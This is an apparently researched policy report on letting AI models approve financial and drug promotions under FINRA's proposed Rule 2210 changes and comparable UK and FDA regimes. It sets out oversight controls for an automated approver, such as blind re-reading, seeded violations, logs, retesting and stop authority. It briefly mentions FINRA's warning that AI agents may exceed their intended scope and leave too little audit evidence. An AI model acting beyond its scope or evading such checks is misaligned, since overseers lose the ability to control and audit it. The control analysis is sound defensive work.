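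FINRA's existing guidance is mostly advisory. *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, says that a firm relying on generative AI for supervision "may consider" the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy in its procedures. Suggested practices include storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people regularly check the outputs for errors or bias. FINRA's Rule 3110, which is binding, requires a reasonably designed supervisory system whatever technology a firm uses.

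The law firm DLA Piper (2025) nevertheless reads the 2026 report as a warning against a "set-it-and-forget-it mindset". In its view, FINRA expects at least some human oversight or adapted quality-control testing as evidence that a firm's written procedures are adequate. A firm that let a model approve material and kept no record of the model's performance would therefore have trouble defending itself, even under the more flexible rule.

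### What commenters asked for

Comments on the notice were due by 11 September 2026, and some came from people who do this work. Sean Mannello, a senior advertising supervision principal at the brokerage Osaic, is one of the people whose approval the rule now requires. In *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Mannello supports the change and objects that the present rule often requires the same review for communications with very different risks. Mannello argues that principals could spend more time on performance figures, complex products and promotional claims if they spent less on routine material.

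Matt Collins also generally supports the proposal but asks how a firm would know which material is low-risk. If a representative produces many podcasts, videos or AI-generated posts, someone may have to review each one just to categorize it. Collins asks whether firms could instead rely on a documented sampling method, and how FINRA would judge whether it was adequate. FINRA does not answer this in the notice.

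A firm with a large volume of material would be tempted to have a model sort it by risk. The model would then apply the categories the firm had written, and would in effect approve whatever it ranked as low-risk.

A commenter who works in model risk management, the discipline banks use to test and control their financial models, argues that firms should supervise the model that drafts communications rather than focus on approving each one. The commenter says review is a reasonable control when a person wrote the communication, but when a model drafts ten thousand, "reviewing any one of them is theater". Under this proposal, firms would test the model against Rule 2210's standards before using it, monitor what it produces, and have people independent of the marketing team challenge the results.

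The argument is persuasive on the problem of volume, since reading one item in ten thousand reveals almost nothing about the rest. But Rule 2210 applies to each communication. An investor who loses money because of one misleading advertisement gains nothing from the accuracy of the others, and the firm is still responsible for that advertisement. Testing the model can reduce violations, but someone must still deal with those that get through.

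Another commenter, who has built compliance systems at a broker-dealer, points out that FINRA writes mostly about AI that drafts communications and only briefly about AI that reviews them. An AI reviewer becomes part of the firm's controls, so the commenter wants records of which model version assessed each communication, monitoring for missed violations and false alarms, and a person assigned to answer for the system. The commenter also asks who will decide whether procedures are "reasonably designed". Firms acting in good faith might adopt very different systems and learn FINRA's interpretation only when it brings a case against them.

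The International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT, 2026) focuses on the second risk factor, the preparer's qualifications. It issues professional credentials, including one for people who oversee AI in investment work, and discloses that it would benefit from a rule that gave credentials more weight. The council argues that when a model writes the material, a firm can usefully assess only the qualifications of the person who signed off on it. It predicts that without guidance, firms will apply the factor to "whoever pressed the button". It wants FINRA to confirm that the factor applies to the person who validated the output or supervised that step, and that firms should record that person's identity.

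ICFDT's interest is a reason to discount its case for credentials, but the problem it describes is real. When no principal has approved a retail communication before use, Rule 2210 requires a record of the name of the person who prepared or distributed it. If a model had approved the item, the person named might be a junior marketer who had no say in which model was used or what it could release.

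Larger organisations had commented on related questions before the notice. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade group, asked FINRA to modernise Rule 2210 so that firms could use technology to improve communications with investors, for example by translating account-opening documents (SIFMA, 2025). The association of state securities regulators, NASAA (2025), was more cautious, warning that firms might use AI they had not fully understood, vetted and tested, and that such systems can produce false or misleading information.

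PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, has opposed a separate relaxation of Rule 2210 that would let firms show projected returns. It argued that projections are inherently misleading in most circumstances. That relaxation concerns what firms may tell investors rather than who must approve it, but like the proposed change to approval, it would replace a fixed restriction with a firm's own procedures.

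### Developments since the comment deadline

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve changes to FINRA's rules, so the request for comment did not itself relax the approval requirement. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the SEC approved the separate amendment on projections in October 2026. FINRA had first raised the idea in February 2017 and filed the latest version in February 2026.

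The amendment is an example of a rule based on procedures. Firms may present projected performance if they have written policies to ensure the projections suit the likely finances and objectives of the audience, explain the assumptions and risks, and keep records of the source. FINRA intends such material for investors with the resources and expertise to evaluate it, and the rule generally excludes mass audiences. An automated reviewer that saw only the advertisement could not tell whether it was lawful, because that depends on who will receive it.

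The SEC already enforces similar rules for investment advisers. In 2024, it fined five advisory firms that had advertised hypothetical performance without adopting the required policies on the intended audience. If FINRA relaxes principal approval, a broker-dealer could face a case about its procedures as well as one about a misleading advertisement.

FINRA published its oversight report for 2027 on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, double the share a year earlier. FINRA warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little or no human involvement, may exceed their intended scope and leave too little evidence for an audit. It suggests safeguards such as detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down.

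Logs matter because a firm may have to explain an approval months later. A principal who approved a promotion can describe what they considered, but a firm that used a model can show only what it recorded. If the vendor has since withdrawn that version of the model, the firm may be unable to run the same check again.

### Other ways to assign responsibility

US drug law does not require anyone to approve a brochure before use. The company is liable if its promotion misbrands the drug, whether or not a medical, legal and regulatory (MLR) committee reviewed it. A model could therefore lawfully be the only reviewer of most drug promotions. The company official who signs Form 2253, the FDA form for submitting promotional material, does not certify having checked every claim.

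Executives can also be personally liable. Misbranding can be a misdemeanour even without intent, and in *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court confirmed that the government can convict a corporate officer who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so. In 2007, three executives of Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty to misdemeanour misbranding after the company misrepresented the addiction risk of OxyContin, though they did not admit to knowing about it. An executive who let a model approve an unlawful promotion could not use never having seen it as a defence.

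UK firms that approve financial promotions for unauthorised businesses must be authorised. Since February 2024, most of them have also needed specific permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), whose rules require them to have the competence and expertise to assess what they approve. A model cannot hold an authorisation, so it cannot be the legal approver. A firm might use a model to do much of the reading, but if nobody at the firm could judge its output, the firm would struggle to show that it had the necessary expertise.

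Senior managers at UK financial firms have a separate duty to take reasonable steps to prevent rule breaches in the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the FCA can act against the manager by showing that they did not take such steps, even if they never read the promotion. The question would be whether it was reasonable to rely on a model, and whether the manager had tested it, kept it under review and acted on its mistakes.

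The 2024 code of practice for the UK drug industry is stricter about who reads the material. A signatory must examine the final form of a promotion and certify that, in their belief, it follows the code and presents the facts about the medicine fairly and truthfully. The signatory is normally a UK-registered doctor or pharmacist. A model has no such registration, and Holah reports that the body administering the code has ruled out AI alone as a substitute for the signatory.

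| System | Who answers | Could a model approve alone? |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA's current rule | The firm, with a named principal for most retail material | No, except for exempt material |
| FINRA's proposal | The firm, with a principal for the categories it selects | Apparently, before first use in other categories |
| US drug law | The company, and executives with authority over the violation | Yes, for most promotions |
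| UK approval of financial promotions | The authorised firm, and the responsible senior manager | No, but it could do much of the reading |
| UK drug industry code | The company, with a named signatory | No |

The European Union's AI Act does not appear to fill the gap. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and mentions the danger of relying too much on their output. But the Act as adopted in 2024 does not list promotional review among its high-risk uses. The closest entries cover systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for their life and health insurance, and a model that checks a bank's loan advertisement does neither.

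### What a vendor's contract can change

A firm that buys an automated reviewer still answers to the regulator for what the reviewer approves. FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system generated them, and has separately reminded firms that they must supervise outsourced work. The FDA likewise sent its warning letter to Purolea, although the firm had blamed an AI agent.

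A firm and its vendor can agree by contract who bears some of the cost of a mistaken approval. The vendor might agree to compensate the firm for losses caused by a software defect, but software contracts commonly limit such payments and leave the customer to check the output. Even generous compensation would not restore a principal's registration or make a misleading advertisement lawful.

The commenter with experience of compliance systems considers it unfair that a broker-dealer pays the fine when a vendor's system fails, because firms depend on vendors to capture messages from each new platform. The commenter proposes protection for firms that can show they chose, tested and monitored the vendor carefully. Extending that protection to automated reviewers would reward firms for testing, but it would also weaken their incentive to catch violations that the tests had missed, and investors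 would bear more of the risk.

FINRA does not generally expect a broker-dealer to verify every assumption in an outside fund manager's projections. The firm must still evaluate the source, consider whether the available information supports the projection, and make sure the presentation complies. By analogy, a firm might not need to know how a vendor trained its model, but it would need evidence that the model can find violations in material like the firm's own.

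The contract can help the firm obtain that evidence. An update can suddenly change the standards a model applies, so a firm would want advance notice of new versions, time to test them, and access to logs that identify the version behind each approval. Without those terms, the firm would be answering for decisions it could not anticipate or reconstruct.

### Does it help to name a person?

The main argument for a named approver is that it gives someone a personal reason to check promotions carefully. A principal whose name is on file with FINRA risks disciplinary action over a careless approval, and can cite that risk when marketing presses for a quick answer. If responsibility belongs only to the firm, each employee may assume that somebody else, or the model, has checked. No experiment described here tested whether a principal's signature helps catch violations.

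Principals had approved the one in ten filings that FINRA staff faulted, so a principal's signature does not ensure that a promotion follows the rules. FINRA's figures leave out how many violations principals stop, and without that number we can't judge whether requiring their approval is worth the cost.

The argument against naming someone is that the person may have no real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The principal with 14 seconds for each market update would be in that position, because they could not read the updates properly and might have had no part in choosing the model that wrote or checked them. The firm could then point to someone who had approved the material, even though that person had prevented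 nothing.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different arrangements. A named principal can be a real safeguard when they have the time to read a fund advertisement, the authority to reject it, and the knowledge to judge it without the model's help. When a model approves thousands of items, it makes more sense to name the person who decides which material the model may release and who can stop the model. That person controls the conditions under which mistakes happen, even though they cannot read every item.

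The UK's senior managers regime comes close to this, because its test is whether the responsible manager took reasonable steps. FINRA's proposal would require firms to keep evidence that they had followed their procedures, but not to name the person who authorised a model to approve material. ICFDT's suggestion would add the name of whoever validated the model's output. That person might not have the power to switch the system off, so a firm that adopted the suggestion would also need to record who did.

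## What oversight would keep an automated approver accountable?

An automated approver is accountable if, after it releases an unlawful promotion, people can find the wrong approval, trace its cause, correct it, and hold a person or firm responsible. The law already holds the firm responsible for what its model releases. But a firm fined for one web page may never learn how many others have the same fault.

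If a model approves an Arbitraer web page that never mentions drowsiness, nobody will find the mistake unless someone reads the page afterward. That person then has to find out whether the model overlooked the omission, used an old label or skipped the check. The company has to take down the page and any others with the same fault. Someone also has to be accountable for the decision to let a model release pages of this kind.

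### Material that a person always reads

A company can require a person to make the final decision on its riskiest material. A drug company might do this for television commercials, comparisons with other drugs, and everything it produces in the months after a label change. The categories should depend on facts that a clerk can check, such as the product, the audience and the format. If the model also judges the risk, it can misread a page when rating it and again when reviewing it, and then approve it without a person checking.

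FINRA checks new member firms more closely by requiring them to file promotions before use during their first year. It found that roughly 60 percent of new firms that filed waited at least 91 business days to do so, which used up much of the year, and it now proposes to start the year at the first filing. A company could similarly put a new automated approver on probation, with people reading everything it approves. The probation should last for a set number of approvals rather than months, because months without approvals provide no evidence of how well the model reviews promotions.

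Medicine offers a precedent for letting software clear some cases without human review. Castanon (2020), in *Technological advances*, reviews cervical screening in Wales, where laboratories look for abnormal cells in smears. In October 2012 the programme began using software to analyse images of the slides. Castanon reports that staff needed to check only about 20 percent of the samples the software judged negative before issuing a result. The programme also merged its laboratories around that time, so its results do not isolate the software's effect.

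Reserving the riskiest promotions for human review takes reviewers' time and delays those campaigns. It also leaves the low-risk items unread by people, so a company needs another way to find out what the model is approving among them.

### Re-reading a random sample of approvals

The most direct check on an automated approver is to have a person review a random sample of its approvals without seeing the model's report. If p is the share of approvals that break a rule, and the reviewer catches every violation, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when p reaches 0.99 percent, so finding no violations puts the rate below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

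Re-readers also miss violations. If a re-reader catches a share s of them, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 is (1 − sp)³⁰⁰, and the upper limit on the violation rate p rises to about 1 percent divided by s. If s is 30 percent, a clean sample shows only that the violation rate is below about 3.3 percent.

| Share of violations the re-reader catches | Limit on the violation rate after 300 clean approvals | Clean approvals needed for a 1% limit |
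|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | About 300 |
| 70% | 1.4% | About 430 |
| 30% | 3.3% | About 1,000 |
| 8% | 12.4% | About 3,700 |

If a model releases 10,000 items a year, limits of 1 and 3.3 percent mean that up to 100 or 330 of them could be unlawful promotions. The last row uses roughly the rate at which the best ordinary judge in Fox and colleagues' clinical tests flagged notes with an omission. A company that re-read its approvals with such a model could get a clean audit even if one approval in eight lacked something important.

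It is realistic to assume that a re-reader catches only 30 percent of the first reader's errors. US laboratories must re-read at least 10 percent of the smears that their staff have judged normal. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) cites a trial in which re-readers caught only 30 percent of abnormal smears at the mildest grade, and none at more serious grades. Most laboratories that measured themselves by re-reading reported detection rates well above 95 percent, but large blinded studies put the true figure around 80 percent. Re-readers expect to find nothing in smears that a colleague has passed, which may explain part of the gap.

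Renshaw and colleagues addressed this by putting the extra reading first. At a Montreal hospital, one staff member looked at each smear quickly, usually for 45 to 90 seconds, and recorded a verdict. Someone else then screened it fully without knowing that verdict. The laboratory calculated what share of the abnormal smears found by full screening the quick reader had also caught, and used that share to correct its estimate of the full screening's detection rate. Over 16 months and 51,792 smears, the corrected rate was 85 to 88 percent, with individual screeners ranging from 64 to 100 percent.

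A company could do the same with promotions. Suppose a person reads 1,000 randomly chosen drafts before the model does. The model then correctly flags 40 violations, of which the person had found 12, or 30 percent. The person also found 6 violations that the model passed. If the person found 30 percent of the violations the model passed, there were 20 of them. The model's detection rate is then 40 out of 60, or 67 percent. Without correcting for the violations the person missed, the rate would appear to be 40 out of 46, or 87 percent.

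This calculation assumes that the violations the model misses are no harder for a person to find than the ones it catches. If both tend to overlook the same omissions, the true number is higher than 20. The company should therefore do the calculation separately for omissions and commissions, though a model that catches few omissions will provide few cases for testing the person. Planting known violations among the drafts would supply more. At least two Welsh laboratories tested their re-readers this way, using slides known to be positive.

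Castanon reports that in Wales, a 60-second re-read of every slide passed as negative prevented as many missed cases as a full re-read of 10 percent, so the programme adopted the quick re-read. For promotions, a minute might be enough to check for two or three essential warnings but not to judge the net impression.

### Making the sample go further

When violations are rare, the company learns little from a random sample because most of it is lawful. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing site, handles this problem. Each day it samples posts that users have seen and estimates what share of views went to posts that broke a policy. The sampling favours posts that many people saw and that another model scored as risky, but every post has some chance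 of being selected.

Pinterest then weights the sampled posts to correct for the bias, so the estimate still describes everything users saw. A post with a 10 percent chance of selection counts as 10 posts, and one with a 1 percent chance counts as 100. Compared with sampling by views alone, the biased sampling raised the share of violating posts in the sample by 6 to 11 times. A drug company could similarly favour emails with large audiences, since an unlawful email to 50,000 patients matters more than one to 50.

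A language model labels the Pinterest samples, at about 95 percent less per label than people cost. People check a random part of its work, so that Pinterest knows its detection rate (r) and its false-alarm rate (f). Dobi and colleagues give the standard correction:

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

Suppose a re-reader objects to 2 percent of approvals, catches 30 percent of violations and wrongly objects to 1 percent of lawful items. The true violation rate is then (0.02 − 0.01) ÷ (0.30 − 0.01), or about 3.4 percent. When violations are very rare, false alarms can dominate the result. If one post in 1,000 breaks the policy and a labeller wrongly flags one lawful post in 1,000, about half of its flags are wrong. A company's samples are small enough for a panel of experts to check each objection, which removes most of this problem.

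The Pinterest system has run daily for more than a year, but it only measures violations and removes nothing. The company keeps the rates confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the measurements have led to fewer violations.

Random re-reading is also slow to detect that a model is approving violations. On average, the number a model approves by the time one is found, including that one, is 1 ÷ (share of approvals sampled × share of violations the re-reader catches). With 300 of 10,000 approvals sampled and a re-reader who catches 30 percent of violations, that is 1 ÷ (0.03 × 0.3), or about 111. This average doesn't depend on how common violations are, because a lower rate only spreads them over more time. Sampling 1,000 approvals reduces it to about 33.

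### Planting known violations

Seeded violations show sooner whether the approver catches violations. The company adds a violation to a lawful brochure and sends it through the queue with the ordinary work. The system must block the brochure from release even if the approver passes it.

The seeded errors should include different kinds of omission. One version of the Arbitraer brochure could leave out drowsiness, another could mention it only in a list on the last page, and a third could mention it but drop the advice about driving. A model that catches only the first is checking for the word "drowsiness", and a single overall score would hide this.

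The company can also use seeds to measure deference. It can attach a false "no problems found" report to a seeded brochure, then check whether reviewers who see the report notice the missing warning less often than reviewers who don't.

Airports have the most experience with this method. Their X-ray systems project images of guns, knives and bombs into scans of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' detection scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

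For each standard deviation a screener scored above the average on the planted images, the odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50 percent higher. But the scores overstated screeners' performance. In the later years screeners caught about 90 percent of the planted images, while over the whole period they caught only 79 percent of the items in covert tests. A company should likewise expect its reviewer to do worse on real violations than on planted ones.

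Buser and colleagues needed about 100 planted images per person to roughly separate stronger screeners from weaker ones, and more than 200 for the precision that experts recommend when a score affects someone's job. The airport planted an image in 2.9 percent of bags. At that rate, an MLR reviewer who reads 1,000 items a year would see only 29 planted items. Judging one reviewer even roughly would take more than three years, so a company can realistically measure only a whole committee or a model.

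Seeds can also become less useful as reviewers learn to recognise them. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening rather than familiarity with the images. They advise replacing the easy ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images, and 34 percent of the images looked artificial or showed an unlikely situation. The problem affected 65 percent of the images projected onto loose items in a tray but 8 percent of those projected into a bag. The most convincing seeds for promotional review would probably be real drafts that reviewers once stopped, with new product names and dates.

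### When the model cannot read or cannot decide

A model may fail to open a file, skip the text inside a picture or return an answer that the software cannot interpret. It is therefore safest to release a promotion only if every required check returns a clear pass, and to have a person review everything else.

Banks have broken this rule in sanctions screening, where software compares customers and payments with lists of people and companies the bank may not deal with. AML Analytics' *FCA Sanctions Screening Findings 2026* reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found some systems that excluded one-word names and names containing digits by default. Names too long for the system failed without an alert, so nobody knew they had not been checked. An automated reviewer of promotions could fail in the same way on a long website or a video without a transcript.

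The rule can send many drafts to a person if the model often gives unreadable answers. About 5.5 percent of the best Capital One model's answers were unreadable. If a draft goes through 50 checks and the failures are independent, 94 percent of drafts would have at least one unreadable answer and need a person. Asking once more after an unreadable answer would cut this to about 14 percent. The company should allow a second try only for unreadable answers. If it also repeated checks that had found a violation, it would give bad drafts another chance to pass.

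Uncertainty is harder to define. One practical sign is that the model reaches different conclusions when it reads the same draft several times, though this will not reveal an omission it always overlooks.

### Retesting before every change

A new model version or a small edit to the instructions can change the standard an automated reviewer applies, so a company should test the whole system before using either. Banks have long tested their financial models this way. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other bank regulators, says that banks generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent business need prevents this, they should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

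The regulators also describe "effective challenge" as criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get it changed. By that standard, a drug company could not leave the test to the marketing team, which wants faster approvals, or to the vendor, which wants to sell the update.

Banks do not have to apply any of this guidance to a language model. The regulators excluded generative AI from it because the technology is new and changing quickly, and they do not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They plan to ask for information about generative AI models, according to the accounting firm KPMG. The guidance describes methods but includes no results to show whether they work.

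Pinterest keeps its language models on fixed versions where it can, and it tests each update against a set of posts labelled by policy experts. Dobi and colleagues call this test "non-negotiable" because the share of violations caught varied by more than 10 percentage points across models. Edits to prompts and policies must also pass expert review and the same test.

For promotions, the main expense of retesting is building the test set, which needs about 290 known violations to reveal a moderate fall in the detection rate. After that, running the model costs little, but experts still have to examine the verdicts that changed. Retesting catches only drift caused by the model or its instructions.

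### Tracing a wrong approval

When someone finds the Arbitraer page without its warning, the company needs a record of how it came to be approved. For each approval, the log should identify:

- the exact file, and where and when the company used it
- the model version, its instructions and the set of rules it applied
- the versions of the label and the cited studies that it read
- the answer to each check, including any failed attempts
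- the person who authorised the model to release that type of material

Suppose the company finds in the log that the model compared the page with a label from before the FDA added the drowsiness warning. It can then search for every approval that used that label and have people review only those, perhaps 214 items. Without the log, they would have to review everything the model had approved since the label changed. Pinterest keeps similar records of prompts, policies and model versions, which its staff search to investigate unusual results.

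The model's written explanation belongs in the log, but it may not be the real reason for the verdict. A better way to find the reason is to run the page again with one thing changed, such as the current label in place of the old one. If the verdict changes, the company has probably found the cause. To run this test, the company needs the old instructions and documents and access to the old model. Storage is cheap, but a company that keeps records without checking them for violations will mostly use them to explain what a regulator has discovered.

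### Stopping the model and recalling material

Somebody must be able to switch the model off for one type of material or for all of it, without first persuading the people who want the campaign released. The company should decide in advance what triggers a stop, such as a confirmed safety omission in a released item, the model's failure to catch a planted error in an essential warning, or a sudden jump in the approval rate with no change in the material.

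At Pinterest, the system alerts an employee on call when a weekly result moves by more than a set amount. Staff then label the same posts again and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting that the change is real. Pinterest can wait for these checks because its system only measures. A company whose model releases drug promotions should stop releases in the affected category first and investigate afterwards. Some of these stops will be unnecessary and will delay lawful campaigns.

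A company can correct a web page within minutes, but it cannot unsend an email, and printed brochures may be in hundreds of clinics. To correct an email or brochure, it has to tell readers what was missing, which it can do only if it recorded who received the material. A company might therefore let a model approve web pages before letting it approve print.

### Checks from outside the company

All the controls described so far depend on the company wanting to find its own mistakes. Outside reviewers have less reason to ignore those mistakes, and they have not seen the model's decision.

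FINRA's filing system is the closest thing to an outside audit in promotional review. In 2023, firms waited an average of 38 business days for the staff's verdict on material already in use, more than twice as long as in 2025. FINRA can also make spot checks or examine the same problem at many firms. A broker-dealer may file material voluntarily, so it could submit a random sample of the posts its model had released and get an independent verdict on each. Since a principal must approve each post before filing, the firm would need to count the violations the principal found during that review. Otherwise, the sample would seem to contain fewer violations than the posts customers saw.

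In sanctions screening, financial regulators test firms' systems directly, using names whose correct result they already know. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, tested 45 systems at 22 institutions in 2023, according to its *Guidelines for establishing and maintaining effective sanctions screening system* (2024). It judged most systems effective overall but found deficiencies at every institution. In the UK regulator's tests, systems identified the right party in 90 percent of alerts for exact matches, according to the trade site A-Team Insight. Exact matches were the simplest cases, and firms had presumably believed that their systems handled them.

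Repeated testing may also improve the systems. AML Analytics (2025) reports that it and South Africa's central bank tested 30 institutions in 2014, which scored on average 83 percent for unaltered names and 70 percent for altered ones. In a 2017 follow-up, the averages were 93 and 89 percent. AML Analytics sells such tests, and the institutions could have improved for other reasons or tuned their software to the test. Still, scores rose most for altered names, which are the harder and more realistic task.

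A regulator could test automated promotional reviewers in the same way, using seeded brochures. The method would work best where nobody disputes that a warning is missing, because many promotions, unlike sanctioned names, have no definite right answer.

### Which control catches which failure

| Control | Omissions | Deference | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads all high-risk material | Catches some, if the person searches unaided | No help if the person sees the verdict first | Limits the harm |
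| Random re-reading | Estimates how many get through | Finds violations that both model and reviewer passed | Detects it slowly, whatever the cause |
| Seeded violations | Measures detection of the kinds planted | Measures it directly, using false passes | Detects it quickly while seeds are fresh |
| Unclear answers count as failures | Catches skipped pages and checks | Little effect | Catches formats a new version cannot read |
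| Retesting before changes | Only if the test set includes them | No effect | Catches changes to the model or prompt |
| Logs | Locate other items with the same gap | Show how often people overrule the model | Help to date a change |
| Stopping and recall | Limit how many people see the item | No effect | Limit the harm |
| Outside audit | Gives an independent view of what was essential | Auditors have not seen the verdict | Reveals distance from the regulator's standard |

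A company that could use only two of these controls would learn most from random re-reading and seeded omissions. Re-reading is slower than seeding, but it can find mistakes that nobody thought to seed.

### Do people face the same standard?

Human principals already approve some promotions that contain violations. FINRA staff find fault with about one in ten of the filings that principals have approved, and few companies test their principals by planting violations. Requiring an error rate below 1 percent from a model that replaces them may seem unfair.

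An imperfect model still benefits the public if it releases fewer violations than people do on the same material, and no more of the serious ones. But the company has to measure both fairly. Suppose an audit finds violations in 3 percent of a model's approvals, but the re-reader catches only 30 percent of violations. The true rate is then 10 percent, the same as the figure FINRA's staff found for people. FINRA's staff presumably miss some violations too, so the true human rate may be higher. Giving the same seeds to the model and to people who have not seen its verdicts would be a fairer comparison.

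Errors that occur at the same rate can do different amounts of harm. Suppose 6 percent of a drug's promotions lack the drowsiness warning because various reviewers missed the omission in scattered cases. A patient who sees three of the drug's promotions has about a 1 in 4,600 chance of never seeing the warning. If a model instead misses the omission in one template that a chain of clinics uses for all its messages to patients, the rate may still be 6 percent, but those patients never see the warning.

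When errors are scattered, another reviewer or another brochure may supply what one left out. A systematic error repeats wherever the same conditions occur, and can affect thousands of items before anyone notices. People make systematic errors too, such as when a committee approves a flawed template or never reviews interviews. But a committee's members have different habits, and a company that replaces them with one model loses that variety.

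Systematic errors are also easier to find and fix. One seed can expose a mistake that affects every item of a certain kind. The company can then find those items in the log, and one change to the instructions may prevent more of them. When a tired reviewer misses a warning, the company learns much less about where the other misses are. An hour spent on controls therefore achieves more when checking a model than a committee.

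### Do the controls cost what automation saves?

FINRA expects that firms relaxing principal approval will have upfront costs for new procedures and may have continuing costs for training, documentation and surveillance. According to Holah, drug companies must also clean up their reference libraries and link each claim to its evidence before a model can use them.

This invented budget is for a company whose reviewers spend half an hour on each of 15,000 items a year, or 7,500 hours in all. Under automated approval, people still read the riskiest 3,000 items and another 2,000 that the model flags or cannot read, and the model releases the remaining 10,000.

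| Work that people still do | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Reading 3,000 high-risk items | 1,500 |
| Reading 2,000 items the model flags or cannot read | 1,000 |
| Re-reading 1,000 approvals | 500 |
| Writing and checking 300 seeds | 300 |
| Retesting for four updates | 160 |
| Total | 3,460 |

The company saves 4,040 hours, or 54 percent. Re-reading, seeding and retesting take 960 hours, less than a fifth of the 5,000 hours the model would save without them. The budget leaves out software, setup and handling recalls, so the real saving would be smaller.

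The result depends on volume, because the sample size a company needs depends on the precision it wants and hardly at all on how much it publishes. With the same proportions, the company would break even at about 2,900 items a year. A firm that reviews 300 items spends 150 hours on them, and seeding and retesting alone would take three times as long. FINRA similarly expects firms with more communications to have lower average costs. A small firm could still use a model to check drafts before a person reads them.

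Firms with very large volumes of promotions may not realistically be able to use human reviewers instead. Collins points out that representatives and outside parties can now produce far more content than a firm's advertising compliance staff can handle. Such a firm would learn much more about what its customers are reading by spending half an hour on each of 1,000 randomly chosen approvals than by spending a few seconds on every item.
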